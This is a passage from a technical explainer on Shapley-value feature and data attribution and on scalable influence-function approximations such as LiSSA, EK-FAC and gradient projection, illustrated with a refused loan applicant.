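Learning a feature's value can change the expected output for reasons unrelated to how the model uses that feature. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that returns 100x + y, with data made up of the equally common (x, y) pairs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the output by 1. Yet working through the formula gives y a conditional score of about −7.9 at (1, 1) and about +16.1 at (1, 0). In these data, y = 0 occurs only together with x = 1, so learning that y is 0 greatly raises the expected output. An applicant who took these scores as advice would try to lower y,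 which would lower the output.

The scores also depend on which features are being scored. Chen and colleagues added body mass index, which their mortality model did not use, to the features being scored, and the scores of the others shrank. In the copy example, if there were ten copies of x₁, including the original, each would get 0.05. The marginal score of x₁ would remain 0.5 however many copies there were.

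Estimating the conditional distribution is also a problem. The obvious way is to average the model's output over people in the data who match the applicant on the known features. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this with 442 diabetes patients and a linear model that used only three of ten features. The seven unused features still got nonzero scores. With a tiny amount of random noise added to the data, no other patient matches on any feature, and all ten scores become identical. Including patients who approximately match makes the scores less sensitive to noise, but they then depend on how close a match has to be.

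Chen and colleagues report that Aas, Jullum and Løland instead draw the unknown features from one of three estimated distributions: a multivariate normal, a Gaussian copula (which keeps each feature's own distribution but models the dependence between features as a multivariate normal does) or one based on the observed cases. This makes the scores usable in practice, but they then depend on an assumption about the data that the reader of an explanation is unlikely to see. Janzing and colleagues rejected the conditional version, but seven years later *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls it standard.

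Chen and colleagues accept both rules and choose between them by purpose. The conditional scores did better in their gene experiment, but a further result somewhat weakens the case for the conditional rule. The original model was a lasso, a kind of regression that tends to put weight on one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. When they switched to an elastic net, which spreads weight across the group, the marginal scores also divided credit among the correlated genes. A researcher who wants credit spread over related features can therefore sometimes train a different model instead of changing the value function.

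### Causal scores

Neither rule describes what would happen if a fact about the applicant changed in the world. If she took a better-paid job, her savings might grow as well. The marginal rule leaves out such effects, while the conditional rule updates the causes of a known feature as well as its effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a value function that sets the known features by intervention and lets the features they cause change in response.

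The scores now depend on which feature is copied from the other. If x₂ is copied from x₁, setting x₂ to 1 does not change x₁, and the scores are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as under the marginal rule. If x₁ is copied from x₂, setting x₂ to 1 also sets x₁ to 1, and each feature scores 0.25. The method can also split a score into direct and indirect parts. In the second case, the 0.25 for x₂ is entirely indirect because the model uses only x₁.

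An alternative, *asymmetric Shapley values*, deliberately gives up the symmetry axiom by averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₁ is copied from x₂, then x₂ always comes first and gets the whole 0.5, while x₁ gets zero even though it is the only feature the model uses.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that a fixed causal order prevents a cause from sharing credit for what it and its effects achieve together. They treat the arrows of a causal diagram, instead of the features, as the players, and show that only their method satisfies four properties: scores follow causal effects, they add up, causes can gain from cooperation with their effects, and each feature gets credit only for influence that originates with it. As with Shapley's own axioms, this result supports the method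 only to the extent that one finds the properties persuasive. All of these methods except the marginal rule, which intervenes only in a limited way, also need a causal diagram of the applicants' lives, and few lenders have one.

| Rule for unknown features | Question about a refused applicant | Scores of x₁ and its copy x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, here (0, 0) | Why did the model give this estimate and not the one for a chosen reference applicant? | 1 and 0 |
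| Marginal | Which entries moved the model away from its average output? | 0.5 and 0 |
| Conditional | How much does learning each fact change the best forecast of the estimate? | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Causal | How would changing each fact in the world, with its consequences, change the estimate? | 0.5 and 0 if x₁ produces x₂; 0.25 and 0.25 if x₂ produces x₁ |

The uniqueness theorem settles how to divide the credit once someone has chosen a game, but it gives no reason to trust one row of the table over another. Sundararajan and Najmi go a little too far when they conclude that having so many versions makes the theorem meaningless. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the wider field and find that every attribution method depends on assumptions like the choice of game, so they want studies to report the value function along with the scores. For a refused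 applicant, this would mean stating what her figures were compared with.

### Training examples as players

The same formula can divide credit among training examples. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) defines the payoff v(S) as the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S, and calls the resulting scores *Data Shapley*. An example's score depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data.

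To explain a single query, we can define the payoff as the negative of the model's loss on that query. A positive score then means that the training example helped, as with an influence score. Because Shapley values are linear in the payoff, an example's scores for separate queries add up to its score for the whole test set.

When the players are training examples, a missing player needs no invented value, because the model can be trained without that example. A convention is needed only for a model with no training data at all. But the formula gives equal weight to every size of training set. If a lender has 40,000 old loans, a tenth of the weight in the average behind each loan's score falls on models trained on fewer than 4,000 of the others. Those small training sets usually contribute more than a tenth of the score, because one more example tends to add less as the training set grows.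 The score therefore describes how the training procedure responds to an example across hypothetical training sets of every size, most of them very different from the one used for the model that refused the applicant. An influence score instead describes the effect of small changes to the full training set.

Ghorbani and Zou also state that the null-player, symmetry and linearity conditions determine the scores up to a constant factor, without efficiency. This claim is too strong. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) points to a class of alternatives, the *semivalues*, that drop efficiency. One of them, the Banzhaf value, averages a player's contribution over all groups with equal weight, so it favors medium-sized groups. Singling out the Shapley value also requires efficiency, the condition that the scores add up to the total.

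### Two duplicate examples

Suppose a model answers a query correctly if its training data include at least one of two identical examples, and incorrectly otherwise. Jia's nearest-neighbor model, which copies the label of the most similar training example, behaves this way. The payoff is 0 with neither example and 1 with one or both.

Deleting one duplicate changes nothing because the other remains, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the points can be added. The duplicate added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets one half. The conditional scores for the copied feature came from the same game with the payoffs halved.

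Both answers are correct. The leave-one-out effects of zero correctly predict what happens if the lender deletes one record, but their sum wrongly suggests that deleting both would be harmless, when it would ruin the prediction. The Shapley values of one half add up to the full loss from deleting both records, but one half is the wrong prediction for deleting either one alone. The duplicates show that a leave-one-out effect is a forecast about one deletion, whereas a Shapley value is a share of a total. Authors often use duplicates to argue that Shapley values are better than leave-one-out effects in general, but the example does not show this.

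Now suppose instead that the model needs both examples to answer correctly. Each leave-one-out effect is 1, but each Shapley value is still one half, because only the example added later changes the answer, and each is added later in half of the orderings. A lender who sees two scores of one half can't tell whether either record could be removed safely or whether removing either would make the answer wrong. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes an interaction index that distinguishes these cases. For two examples, it subtracts the sum of their separate effects from their joint effect, which gives −1 for the duplicates and +1 for the pair that the model needs together. But this requires a score for every pair as well as one for every example.

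An influence function usually gives a result similar to leave-one-out here. If the model fits both duplicates closely, the gradient of the loss on each is near zero, and so is the influence score. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, work out the general case for an idealized model in which the training data fall into groups of m interchangeable examples, and missing a whole group lowers performance by ρ. When m is at least two, every leave-one-out effect is exactly zero, and every Shapley value is ρ/m. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment with a small neural network. Only the point without a neighbor in its cluster had a nonzero leave-one-out effect. It also had the highest Shapley value, and points in larger clusters had smaller values.

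So in a large, repetitive data set, a list of near-zero influence scores may mean that no record mattered to the query, or that many did but each had others that could take its place. *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) addresses this by treating predefined groups of examples as the players. If the two duplicates form one player, that player's Shapley value and leave-one-out effect are both 1. This works well when the groups are known in advance, such as all loans from one branch.

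The choice of players matters even more if money depends on the scores. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* proposes paying copyright owners according to their Shapley values, and objects to leave-one-out because two owners of nearly identical data could both get nothing. With Shapley values, the two share equally if each owner is a player. But if each file is a player, one owner can raise their share from half to two thirds by submitting a second copy of the same work, because they then hold two of the three interchangeable files. Ghorbani and Zou are more cautious and say they do not propose paying people exactly according to their data's scores.

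Bai and Zhi add that a Shapley value is a poor guide for choosing a small training set. Duplicates have equal scores, so choosing the highest-scoring examples can select both, even though the second adds nothing after the first. In their idealized model, with ten equally valuable groups and a large pool, choosing ten examples by score would be no better than choosing at random and would cover about 6.5 groups on average. In their experiment, selection by Shapley value covered 6.0 of the ten groups, compared with 9.7 for a procedure that recalculated after every choice what each example would add.

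## Proofs about what Shapley explanations can and cannot show

A counterexample can disprove some conclusions that readers draw from Shapley scores. The models in this section are small enough that we can calculate their Shapley scores exactly, so the incorrect conclusions don't result from computational error.

### A feature that fixes the output and scores zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a regression tree, a model that predicts a number by testing one feature at a time. The tree has two features, each 0 or 1. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ is 0, the output is −1/2 when x₂ is 0 and 3/2 when x₂ is 1. The input to explain is (1, 1). Since x₂ has no effect when x₁ is 1, x₁ alone seems to explain the output.

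With all four inputs equally likely, the payoffs are:

| What is known | Possible outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Learning x₁ first raises the average by 1/4, but learning it after x₂ lowers the average by 1/4, so x₁ scores zero. Learning x₂ first adds 1/2 and learning it second adds nothing, so x₂ scores 1/4. The scores add up to 1/4, the difference between the output (1) and the average output (3/4).

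Because the features are independent, the marginal and conditional rules agree, so switching between them doesn't help. Comparing the input with one baseline at a time shows where the zero comes from. The feature x₁ scores 1/2 against (0, 0) and −1/2 against (0, 1). It scores zero against the other two baselines because they have the same x₁ as the input.

This tree, shifted and rescaled, could be a loan model. Suppose the model estimates a 70 percent risk of default for every application made through a broker, perhaps because brokers report incomes unreliably. Direct applicants get 10 percent if they have a steady income and 90 percent if they don't. The refused applicant used a broker and has no steady income, so her estimate is 70 percent. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the average is 60 percent. Her use of a broker gets a Shapley value of zero, and her lack of a steady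 income gets the full 10-point difference between her estimate and the average. Yet with a steady income and the same broker, her estimate would still have been 70 percent.

The same problem arises with other numbers. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), by the same authors, gives an example in which the two outputs at x₁ = 0 are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α. For any α, x₁ scores zero and x₂ scores α, so x₂, the feature that changes nothing, can have an arbitrarily large score. The paper also constructs examples whose output varies smoothly with the features, so the jumps in a tree's output don't explain the problem.

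It is less clear how often this happens. Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, checked every non-constant yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features. More than 99 percent had at least one of the problems they list. None had the complete reversal seen in the tree, where every feature that matters scores zero and every feature that doesn't gets a nonzero score.

### A value function based on guarantees

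Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change the payoffs. A set of known features gets a payoff of 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and 0 otherwise. The four payoffs in the tree become 0, 1, 0 and 1, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

A feature's *corrected SHAP score* is zero exactly when the feature is *irrelevant*, meaning that it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. The scores depend only on whether outputs differ, so they also work for models whose outputs are categories with no numerical order.

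This also means that the corrected scores do not reflect how much outputs differ. Take the model 100x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with independent features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The ordinary scores are 50 and 0.5. Guaranteeing an output of exactly 101 requires fixing both features, so the corrected scores are one half each. For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues allow a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same. With a tolerance of 5, fixing x₁ is enough, and the scores become 1 and 0. Users must choose this tolerance, much as users of ordinary SHAP must choose a value function.

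Checking a guarantee is also hard for complex models, so for these nuSHAP checks it only against a sample of cases. The "guarantee" then means that no case in the sample contradicts it. The paper reports "essentially no correlation" between nuSHAP's rankings and SHAP's on eleven data sets, but its figures are more mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between the top-ranked features ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a standard data set of iris flowers. Low overlap doesn't show which ranking is better, since the two tools measure different things.

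In the loan example, the corrected scores assign all the importance to the use of a broker. But if the applicant went directly to the lender and changed nothing else, her estimated risk would rise from 70 to 90 percent. It would fall to 10 percent only if she also had a steady income. So she can't rely on either kind of score to decide what to change.

### What the tree refutes

Defenders of SHAP can reply that the definition of its scores doesn't require them to identify features that guarantee the output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) criticizes the method but describes one reading that makes sense of it, in which the scores explain why the model gave this output and not its average output. In the tree, x₂ = 1 accounts for the above-average output, and x₁ = 1 pushes the forecast up or down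 by equal amounts depending on what is already known. The tree doesn't violate the null-player axiom, because the axiom doesn't imply that a feature with a score of zero never adds anything.

This reply is right about the definition, but it limits what SHAP can show. The average may be an odd thing to compare with. As Kumar and colleagues point out, it need not be a possible output, and the tree never returns 3/4. It also depends on cases that have little to do with the one being explained. Marques-Silva and Huang imagine a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. For one honors student the prediction is 1, and her honors status alone guarantees it, but that status scores zero. If the predictions for non-honors arts students drop from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, honors status becomes her top-ranked feature. The reason is simple, though Marques-Silva and Huang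 call it "inscrutable". The change lowers the average prediction from 17/12 to 11/12, and the scores add up to the difference between her prediction and that average. But a student who sees only her own scores cannot know this.

The critics cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko for the view they attack, that a score of zero indicates no contribution. The tree refutes that view and the assumption that the feature with the largest score is the one that keeps the output fixed, but it does not refute the claim that SHAP correctly divides the prediction's difference from the average among the features. In a conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) calls rigorous explanation with SHAP "a myth", which follows only if a rigorous explanation has to identify features that guarantee the prediction.

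### One score, opposite behavior

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a more general result, which applies to any method that is *complete*, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus the average output, and *linear* in the sense of the Shapley axiom. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. Suppose a user sees the scores for one input and has to infer how the model behaves near that input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output responds to the feature at all. The paper proves that such a method can do no better at this than random guessing.

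An example from Kumar and colleagues, slightly extended, shows how this is possible. Let a model have a single feature x that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the output be

f(x) = 2x + c(x² − 1)

for some number c. At x = 1 the second term vanishes, so the output is 2. The average of x² is 1, so the second term also vanishes on average, and the average output is 0. With only one feature, completeness already fixes the score at 2 − 0 = 2, whatever c is. But the slope of the function at x = 1 is 2 + 2c, which can be any number. If c is 0, raising x raises the output. If c is −1, which is Kumar and colleagues' own example, x = 1 is the peak and any change lowers the output. If c is −3, the output falls steeply as x rises.

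Suppose a reader who sees a score of 2 concludes, with probability p, that raising x slightly will help. The reader is right with probability p when c is 0 and with probability 1 − p when c is −3. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the score and flipped a coin. No way of reading the score can raise this total, because the score is the same in both cases.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The family of possible models must be rich enough to allow different behavior near the input without restricting behavior elsewhere, and neural networks easily meet this condition. The distribution behind the average must also include inputs outside the neighborhood, because changes to the model's behavior there keep the average, and therefore the score, the same. With several features, linearity allows the same trick to work on one feature's curve at a time.

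This worst-case result shows that models exist for which the scores are useless for these inferences, but not how common such models are in practice. A reader who knows that the model is linear can rule out every value of c except 0 and recover the slope from the score. The gradient directly gives the effect of very small changes to a feature. For larger changes, the simplest approach is to run the model again with the feature changed, and Bilodeau and colleagues argue that repeated runs can do better than complex attribution methods once the user has defined the task. To learn the effect of closing two accounts, the applicant needs one more run of the model with two fewer accounts, for which a SHAP score is a poor substitute.

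### Correlated features and retraining

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of them by overall importance to a model can do three things at once: agree with the model, stay the same if the model is retrained with a different random seed, and put every pair of features in order. A ranking by the average size of each feature's SHAP scores is one example. The result is relevant to lenders because they retrain their models.

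The proof is short. If one training run produces a model that relies more on income and another produces one that relies more on the debt-to-income ratio, a ranking that stays the same across runs must contradict one of the two models unless it ranks the features equally. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

The logic is simple, so the main question is how often retraining reverses the order. The paper argues that a reversal must happen if the training procedure treats the correlated features alike and some randomness decides which one it uses more. It reports unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public data sets. Its predictions about the size of the effect are less reliable. For boosted trees, which are trained one after another to correct earlier errors, its basic formula makes the favored feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times as important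 as the other, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 this gives 5.3, but the measured ratio was about 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep.

Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the scores, so that interchangeable features come out roughly tied. Like influence scores averaged over many models, these averages describe the training procedure and not the one model that refused the applicant. The ranking for that model may be perfectly accurate even if next month's model would reverse it. Caraker and colleagues accordingly say that their result is not a criticism of SHAP. They also report that conditional scores offer no escape when the features have equal causal effects. This fits the earlier example of a copied feature, which the conditional rule left tied with the original. (They are mistaken, though, in describing Bilodeau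 and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. SHAP has both.)

### Whether the axioms suit a model

Kumar and colleagues object more broadly that axioms designed for sharing out a payoff are much less compelling when the players are features. They mainly criticize additivity, the part of the linearity axiom that concerns the sum of two games. Additivity makes sense for costs. If three towns jointly pay for a reservoir and a road, each town's total bill should be the sum of its two bills. Adding two games played by features has no such obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues quote Osborne and Rubinstein, who call additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms listed in their game theory textbook. But without additivity, the Shapley value is no longer the only solution that satisfies the axioms.

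Shapley values can give two features equal credit even when the output is far more sensitive to one of them. One example is a model that multiplies two independent features, each of which averages zero. At the input (10, 0.1), the model outputs 1. If either feature is unknown, the average output is 0, so each feature gets half the credit. Yet raising x₁ by 1 would add only 0.1 to the output, while raising x₂ by 1 would add 10.

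The best reply is that additivity seems necessary to get meaningful scores for models such as 100x₁ + x₂, as Kumar and colleagues concede in the same paper. Without additivity, one could give zero to features that never contribute and divide everything else equally among the rest. At (1, 1), both features would then get 25.25, although x₁ has a hundred times the effect of x₂. Models are also added together in practice. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, and additivity ensures that the forest's scores are the averages of the trees' scores.

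For the product, an equal split is reasonable if the aim is to divide the gap from the average, because replacing either feature with its average reduces the output to zero. The split misleads only readers who take the scores as a measure of sensitivity, the same mistake as in the one-feature example.

Kumar and colleagues also argue that Shapley values conflict with how people explain things. Suppose a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. People tend to name the temperature as the cause, because it is necessary and neither mutation is, whereas the Shapley value divides the credit among all three. The conflict is smaller than Kumar and colleagues suggest, because the Shapley value also favors the necessary cause. If the payoff is 1 when the known factors are enough to produce long wings and 0 otherwise, the temperature gets 2/3 and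 each mutation 1/6. But the Shapley value has to give the mutations some credit, while a person might leave them out.

### Interactions inside single scores

The case for SHAP is strongest for *generalized additive models*, which in their basic form add up one curve per feature. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends SHAP on the grounds that its scores, plotted against a feature's values, reproduce the slope of a linear model and the curve of an additive one. The post also argues that one misleading case is no more reason to abandon a method than one electric shock is to abandon toasters. This defense is fair, but the agreement it relies on covers only models without interactions, and the post acknowledges that interactions make interpretation "a bit tricky".

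In a 2023 blog post about a talk by the machine learning researcher Ulrike von Luxburg, Jessica Hullman described a theorem that makes this limit precise. *n-Shapley values* give scores to groups of up to n features as well as to single features, and they still add up to the output. Under the theorem, they recover the model exactly, as a generalized additive model that includes terms for groups of features, if n is at least the number of features in the model's largest interaction. Ordinary SHAP has n = 1, so the theorem guarantees exact recovery only when the model has no interactions.

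For the regression tree, n = 2 is enough. At (1, 1), x₁ alone contributes 1/4, x₂ alone contributes 1/2, and the pair contributes −1/2. These terms and the average of 3/4 add up to the output of 1. Ordinary SHAP splits the pair's −1/2 equally between the two features, so x₁ gets 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 and x₂ gets 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The zero that Létoffé and colleagues object to therefore combines a positive effect of x₁ with half of a negative interaction. A reader who saw all three terms would not conclude that x₁ was unimportant.

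The number of terms grows quickly. If a loan model is a sum of trees three levels deep, no interaction involves more than three features, so n = 3 recovers it exactly. But with thirty features, the explanation has 30 scores for single features, 435 for pairs and 4,060 for triples. A deep network can have interactions of any size. Hullman concluded from the talk that the guarantees work best in simple settings, where people hardly need an explanation.

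## Computing influence in large networks and the error this adds

In a large network, the Hessian in the influence formula is too big to compute in full, and the training gradients are too big to store.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so the block for this layer has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries and takes up more than 500 terabytes at two bytes per entry. K-FAC, an approximation explained below, replaces the block with two matrices that have 34 million entries in total and take up less than 70 megabytes.

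The volume of training gradients makes them hard to store. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) puts the gradient of a single training example at 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters, so a million examples would need 16 petabytes.

First multiplying the inverse Hessian by the query's gradient gives one vector, and the score of each training example is the dot product of that vector with the example's gradient. This order requires only one multiplication by the inverse Hessian per query, however many training examples there are.

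### An iterative solver

Koh and Liang used an algorithm called LiSSA, which never writes the Hessian down. It relies on the series

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …

which holds for any a between 0 and 2, and which has an equivalent for matrices. Each new term requires multiplying a vector by the Hessian. Software can do this at roughly the cost of two gradient computations, and LiSSA uses a small random batch of training data each time.

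The series converges quickly where the curvature is large and slowly where it is small. For a curvature of 0.5, the running totals start at 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and soon approach the right answer of 2. For a curvature of 0.001, the right answer is 1,000, but the first 100 terms add up to only 95, the first 1,000 to 632 and the first 5,000 to 993. Large networks have curvatures of very different sizes, so, as Wang and colleagues report, LiSSA can need thousands of iterations, and it has to start again for every query.

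Stopping early amounts to unintended damping. The total of 95 after 100 terms is what a damping of about 0.0095 would have given. This suppresses low-curvature directions most, and Wang and colleagues found that those directions are essential for good influence estimates. LiSSA's advantage is that it discards nothing in principle, and more computation always brings it closer to the exact answer.

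### From the Hessian to EK-FAC

The main alternative is to replace the Hessian with a matrix that is easy to invert. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual approximation into steps, each of which introduces some error.

The Gauss-Newton Hessian leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. The missing part shrinks to zero as the model gets closer to fitting every training example. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, a and b, both equal to 1, and the loss is half the squared error. If the target is 1, the model fits perfectly and the Gauss-Newton Hessian is exact. If the target is 3, the Gauss-Newton Hessian gives a curvature of 4 when both weights rise together and 0 when one rises and the other falls. The true values are 0 and 4, so the approximation swaps the directions of high and zero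 curvature.

*The block-diagonal approximation* ignores interactions between layers so that each layer's block of the curvature matrix can be inverted separately. Treat a and b as two layers and set the target back to 1. A small rise in a and an equal fall in b leave the output almost unchanged, so the true curvature in that direction is 0. The approximation gives 2 because it leaves out the interaction through which one layer can compensate for the other.

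*K-FAC*, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, approximates each layer's Gauss-Newton block using two much smaller matrices. The gradient for a weight is the input it multiplies times the gradient of the loss with respect to the output it feeds. Each entry in the block is the average, over the data, of the product of two such gradients. K-FAC averages the product of the two inputs and the product of the two output gradients separately, then multiplies the averages. Two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices therefore generate all 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, and inverting them is enough to invert the approximate block.

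K-FAC discards any connection between the size of an input and the size of the output gradient. Suppose the input and output gradient for a single weight are both 2 in half of the cases and both 0 in the rest. The true curvature is 8, but K-FAC gives 4. If the output gradient is instead 2 when the input is 0, and 0 when the input is 2, the true curvature is 0, but K-FAC still gives 4.

*EK-FAC* corrects part of this error. The K-FAC matrix has a set of directions (eigenvectors), each with a curvature (eigenvalue). EK-FAC keeps the directions but replaces each curvature with the average squared gradient measured along that direction, which adds 16.8 million numbers for the layer in question. In the example with one weight, this recovers the correct 8 or 0. In a real layer the directions can also be wrong, and changing the curvatures doesn't correct them. EK-FAC also covers only linear and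 convolutional layers.

### Which shortcut does the damage

Hong and colleagues found that more accurate Hessians consistently gave better scores, which wasn't obvious in advance because the influence formula is itself only an approximation for a neural network. They used networks small enough for the exact calculation, with 1,617 training images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and retrained about 5,000 times for each setting to compute the LDS. The exact Hessian and the Gauss-Newton Hessian did best, followed by the block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

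The table shows how much of the total error in the Hessian, and of the total fall in the LDS, comes from each of the four steps. It covers an eight-layer network after 10 and 1,000 passes through the training data.

| Step | Share of error, 10 passes | Share of LDS loss, 10 passes | Share of error, 1,000 passes | Share of LDS loss, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
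| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues, the difference between the last two methods, account for most of the error and most of the loss in score quality. In their figures, the eigenvalues account for most of the error in five of the eight settings, but never for more than 46 percent of the fall in the LDS, so the second claim is unsupported. Early in training, when the model fits the data badly, the Gauss-Newton step added hardly any error to the matrix but caused most of the loss in score quality. The size of an error in the Hessian is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects the scores.

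These networks are tiny, and the experiment used no damping, unlike normal practice. Damping reduces the effect of errors in the smallest eigenvalues, so the shares could be different in a language model. But results from larger networks support the broader conclusion. Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it with LiSSA-style iterations. If the true curvature in some direction is 0.001, the correct answer is its inverse, 1,000. If EK-FAC estimates the curvature as 0.002, the first answer is 500, the next two are 750 and 875, and the tenth is 999. In practice, ASTRA needs hundreds of iterations, while LiSSA can need thousands. On a convolutional network, ASTRA reached an LDS of 0.6 with scores averaged over several models, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

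### Compressing the gradients

The training gradients are the same for every query, so it makes sense to compute them once and keep a short summary of each. The simplest summary is a *random projection*, which multiplies the gradient by a random matrix with few rows. Dot products between the resulting short vectors approximate those between the original gradients.

TRAK projects the whole gradient in this way. It then adjusts for curvature with a matrix that is computed from the projected gradients and is small enough to invert. Finally, it averages the scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data. But reducing the gradient of the 4,096 by 4,096 layer to 4,096 numbers takes a random matrix with 69 billion entries.

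LoGra uses the same structure as K-FAC. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the layer's gradient is the product of a vector of inputs and a vector of output gradients. LoGra projects these two vectors separately, for instance from 4,096 numbers to 64 each, and then multiplies them. The result again has 4,096 numbers (64 × 64), but the two random matrices together have only about half a million entries. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present a software library that supports both kinds of projection, and use four graphics processors to run attribution on models of up to 110 billion parameters.

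TrackStar covers a language model's entire pretraining data. Its substitute for the Hessian, as Sindlinger and colleagues describe it, comes from the compressed gradients of both the training examples and the queries. TrackStar also scales the vectors to unit length, so a training example doesn't score higher just because its gradient is large. The resulting scores are closer to a measure of similarity than to a prediction of how the loss would change. Storage is now the main obstacle, since the index of compressed gradients can take up 87 terabytes, according to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

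Random projection adds noise to every score. With 4,096 numbers per gradient, two unrelated gradients will typically appear to have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. Among a million unrelated examples, the highest similarity due to chance alone would be around 0.075, so an example with a true similarity of 0.05 could easily be indistinguishable from them. Compression is therefore riskier for finding the few most influential examples than for adding up scores over large groups.

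Choosing the directions carefully works better than choosing them at random. Heo and colleagues first rescale each gradient so that directions with low curvature count for more, as they do in the influence formula. They prove that, for queries not known in advance, the best summary of a given length keeps the directions in which the rescaled training gradients are largest on average. Their method approximates this summary and stores only the sign of each number, plus one shared scale per layer, so the same storage holds many more directions. On GPT-2, a small language model, 96 kilobytes per example gave a higher LDS than the competing methods did with 1,536.

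For a model with 32 billion parameters, they reduced each gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes. Retraining such a model many times was infeasible, so they measured how well the compressed scores reproduced EK-FAC's ranking. This detects errors from compression but not errors in EK-FAC itself. On GPT-2, they found that the methods closest to EK-FAC also tended to have the highest LDS, but nobody knows whether this holds for a model more than two hundred times larger.

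### Influence without a Hessian

Kreer and colleagues estimate influence without the Hessian. To compute their *Bayesian influence function*, they make many small random changes to the trained parameters and record the loss on each training example and each query after every change. The influence score for a training example and a query is the covariance between their losses. If the loss on an old loan and the loss on the refused application tend to rise and fall together, the old loan supported the refusal.

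The random changes come from noisy training steps that favor parameters with a low training loss, with an added pull that keeps the parameters close to their original values. Kreer and colleagues show that, for a model with a well-behaved minimum, the covariance is approximately the damped influence function, where the damping is the strength of the pull. The covariance also includes some effects of curvature that the ordinary formula leaves out. For the mean of 1, 2 and 9 and a query at 3, the predicted effect of removing the 9 is −1.61 without the added pull, which is close to the influence formula's −1.67 and has the same wrong sign.

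The sources of error differ from EK-FAC's. More data can't remove the error from K-FAC's two-matrix structure, whereas more random draws reduce the noise in a covariance. But sampling a neural network's parameters properly is difficult, and the sampler may be biased in ways that more draws don't correct. The user must also choose the strength of the pull and the amount of noise, which partly determine what the score measures.

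On an image classifier with about two million parameters, the method matched EK-FAC's LDS but took about five times as long. On a language model with 14 million parameters, it did worse than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to poorer sampling. On the largest language models they tried, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, but in a comparison using only 400 training sequences and 18 queries. Every random draw requires running the model on all the training examples and queries under study, so the advantage shrinks as their number grows. Kreer and colleagues had no retraining results at that size to show whether the method's scores were as good as EK-FAC's.

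### Differentiating back through training

MAGIC, the single-model method by Ilyas and Engstrom, obtains its exact derivative by working backwards through the training run.

For example, the two-step run on 1, 2 and 9 moved the fit from 0 to 2 and then to 3. For a query at 1, the loss rises at a rate of 2 per unit of fit at the end of the run. In the last step, the 9 raised the fit by 1.17, which contributes 2 × 1.17 = 2.33. That step also halved any earlier change to the fit, so the rate for changes made in the first step is 1. The 9 raised the fit by 1.5 in that first step, which contributes another 1.5. The total is 3.83, so MAGIC predicts that removing the 9 would change the query's loss by −3.83. The same backward pass gives scores of −0.33 for the 2 and +0.17 for the 1.

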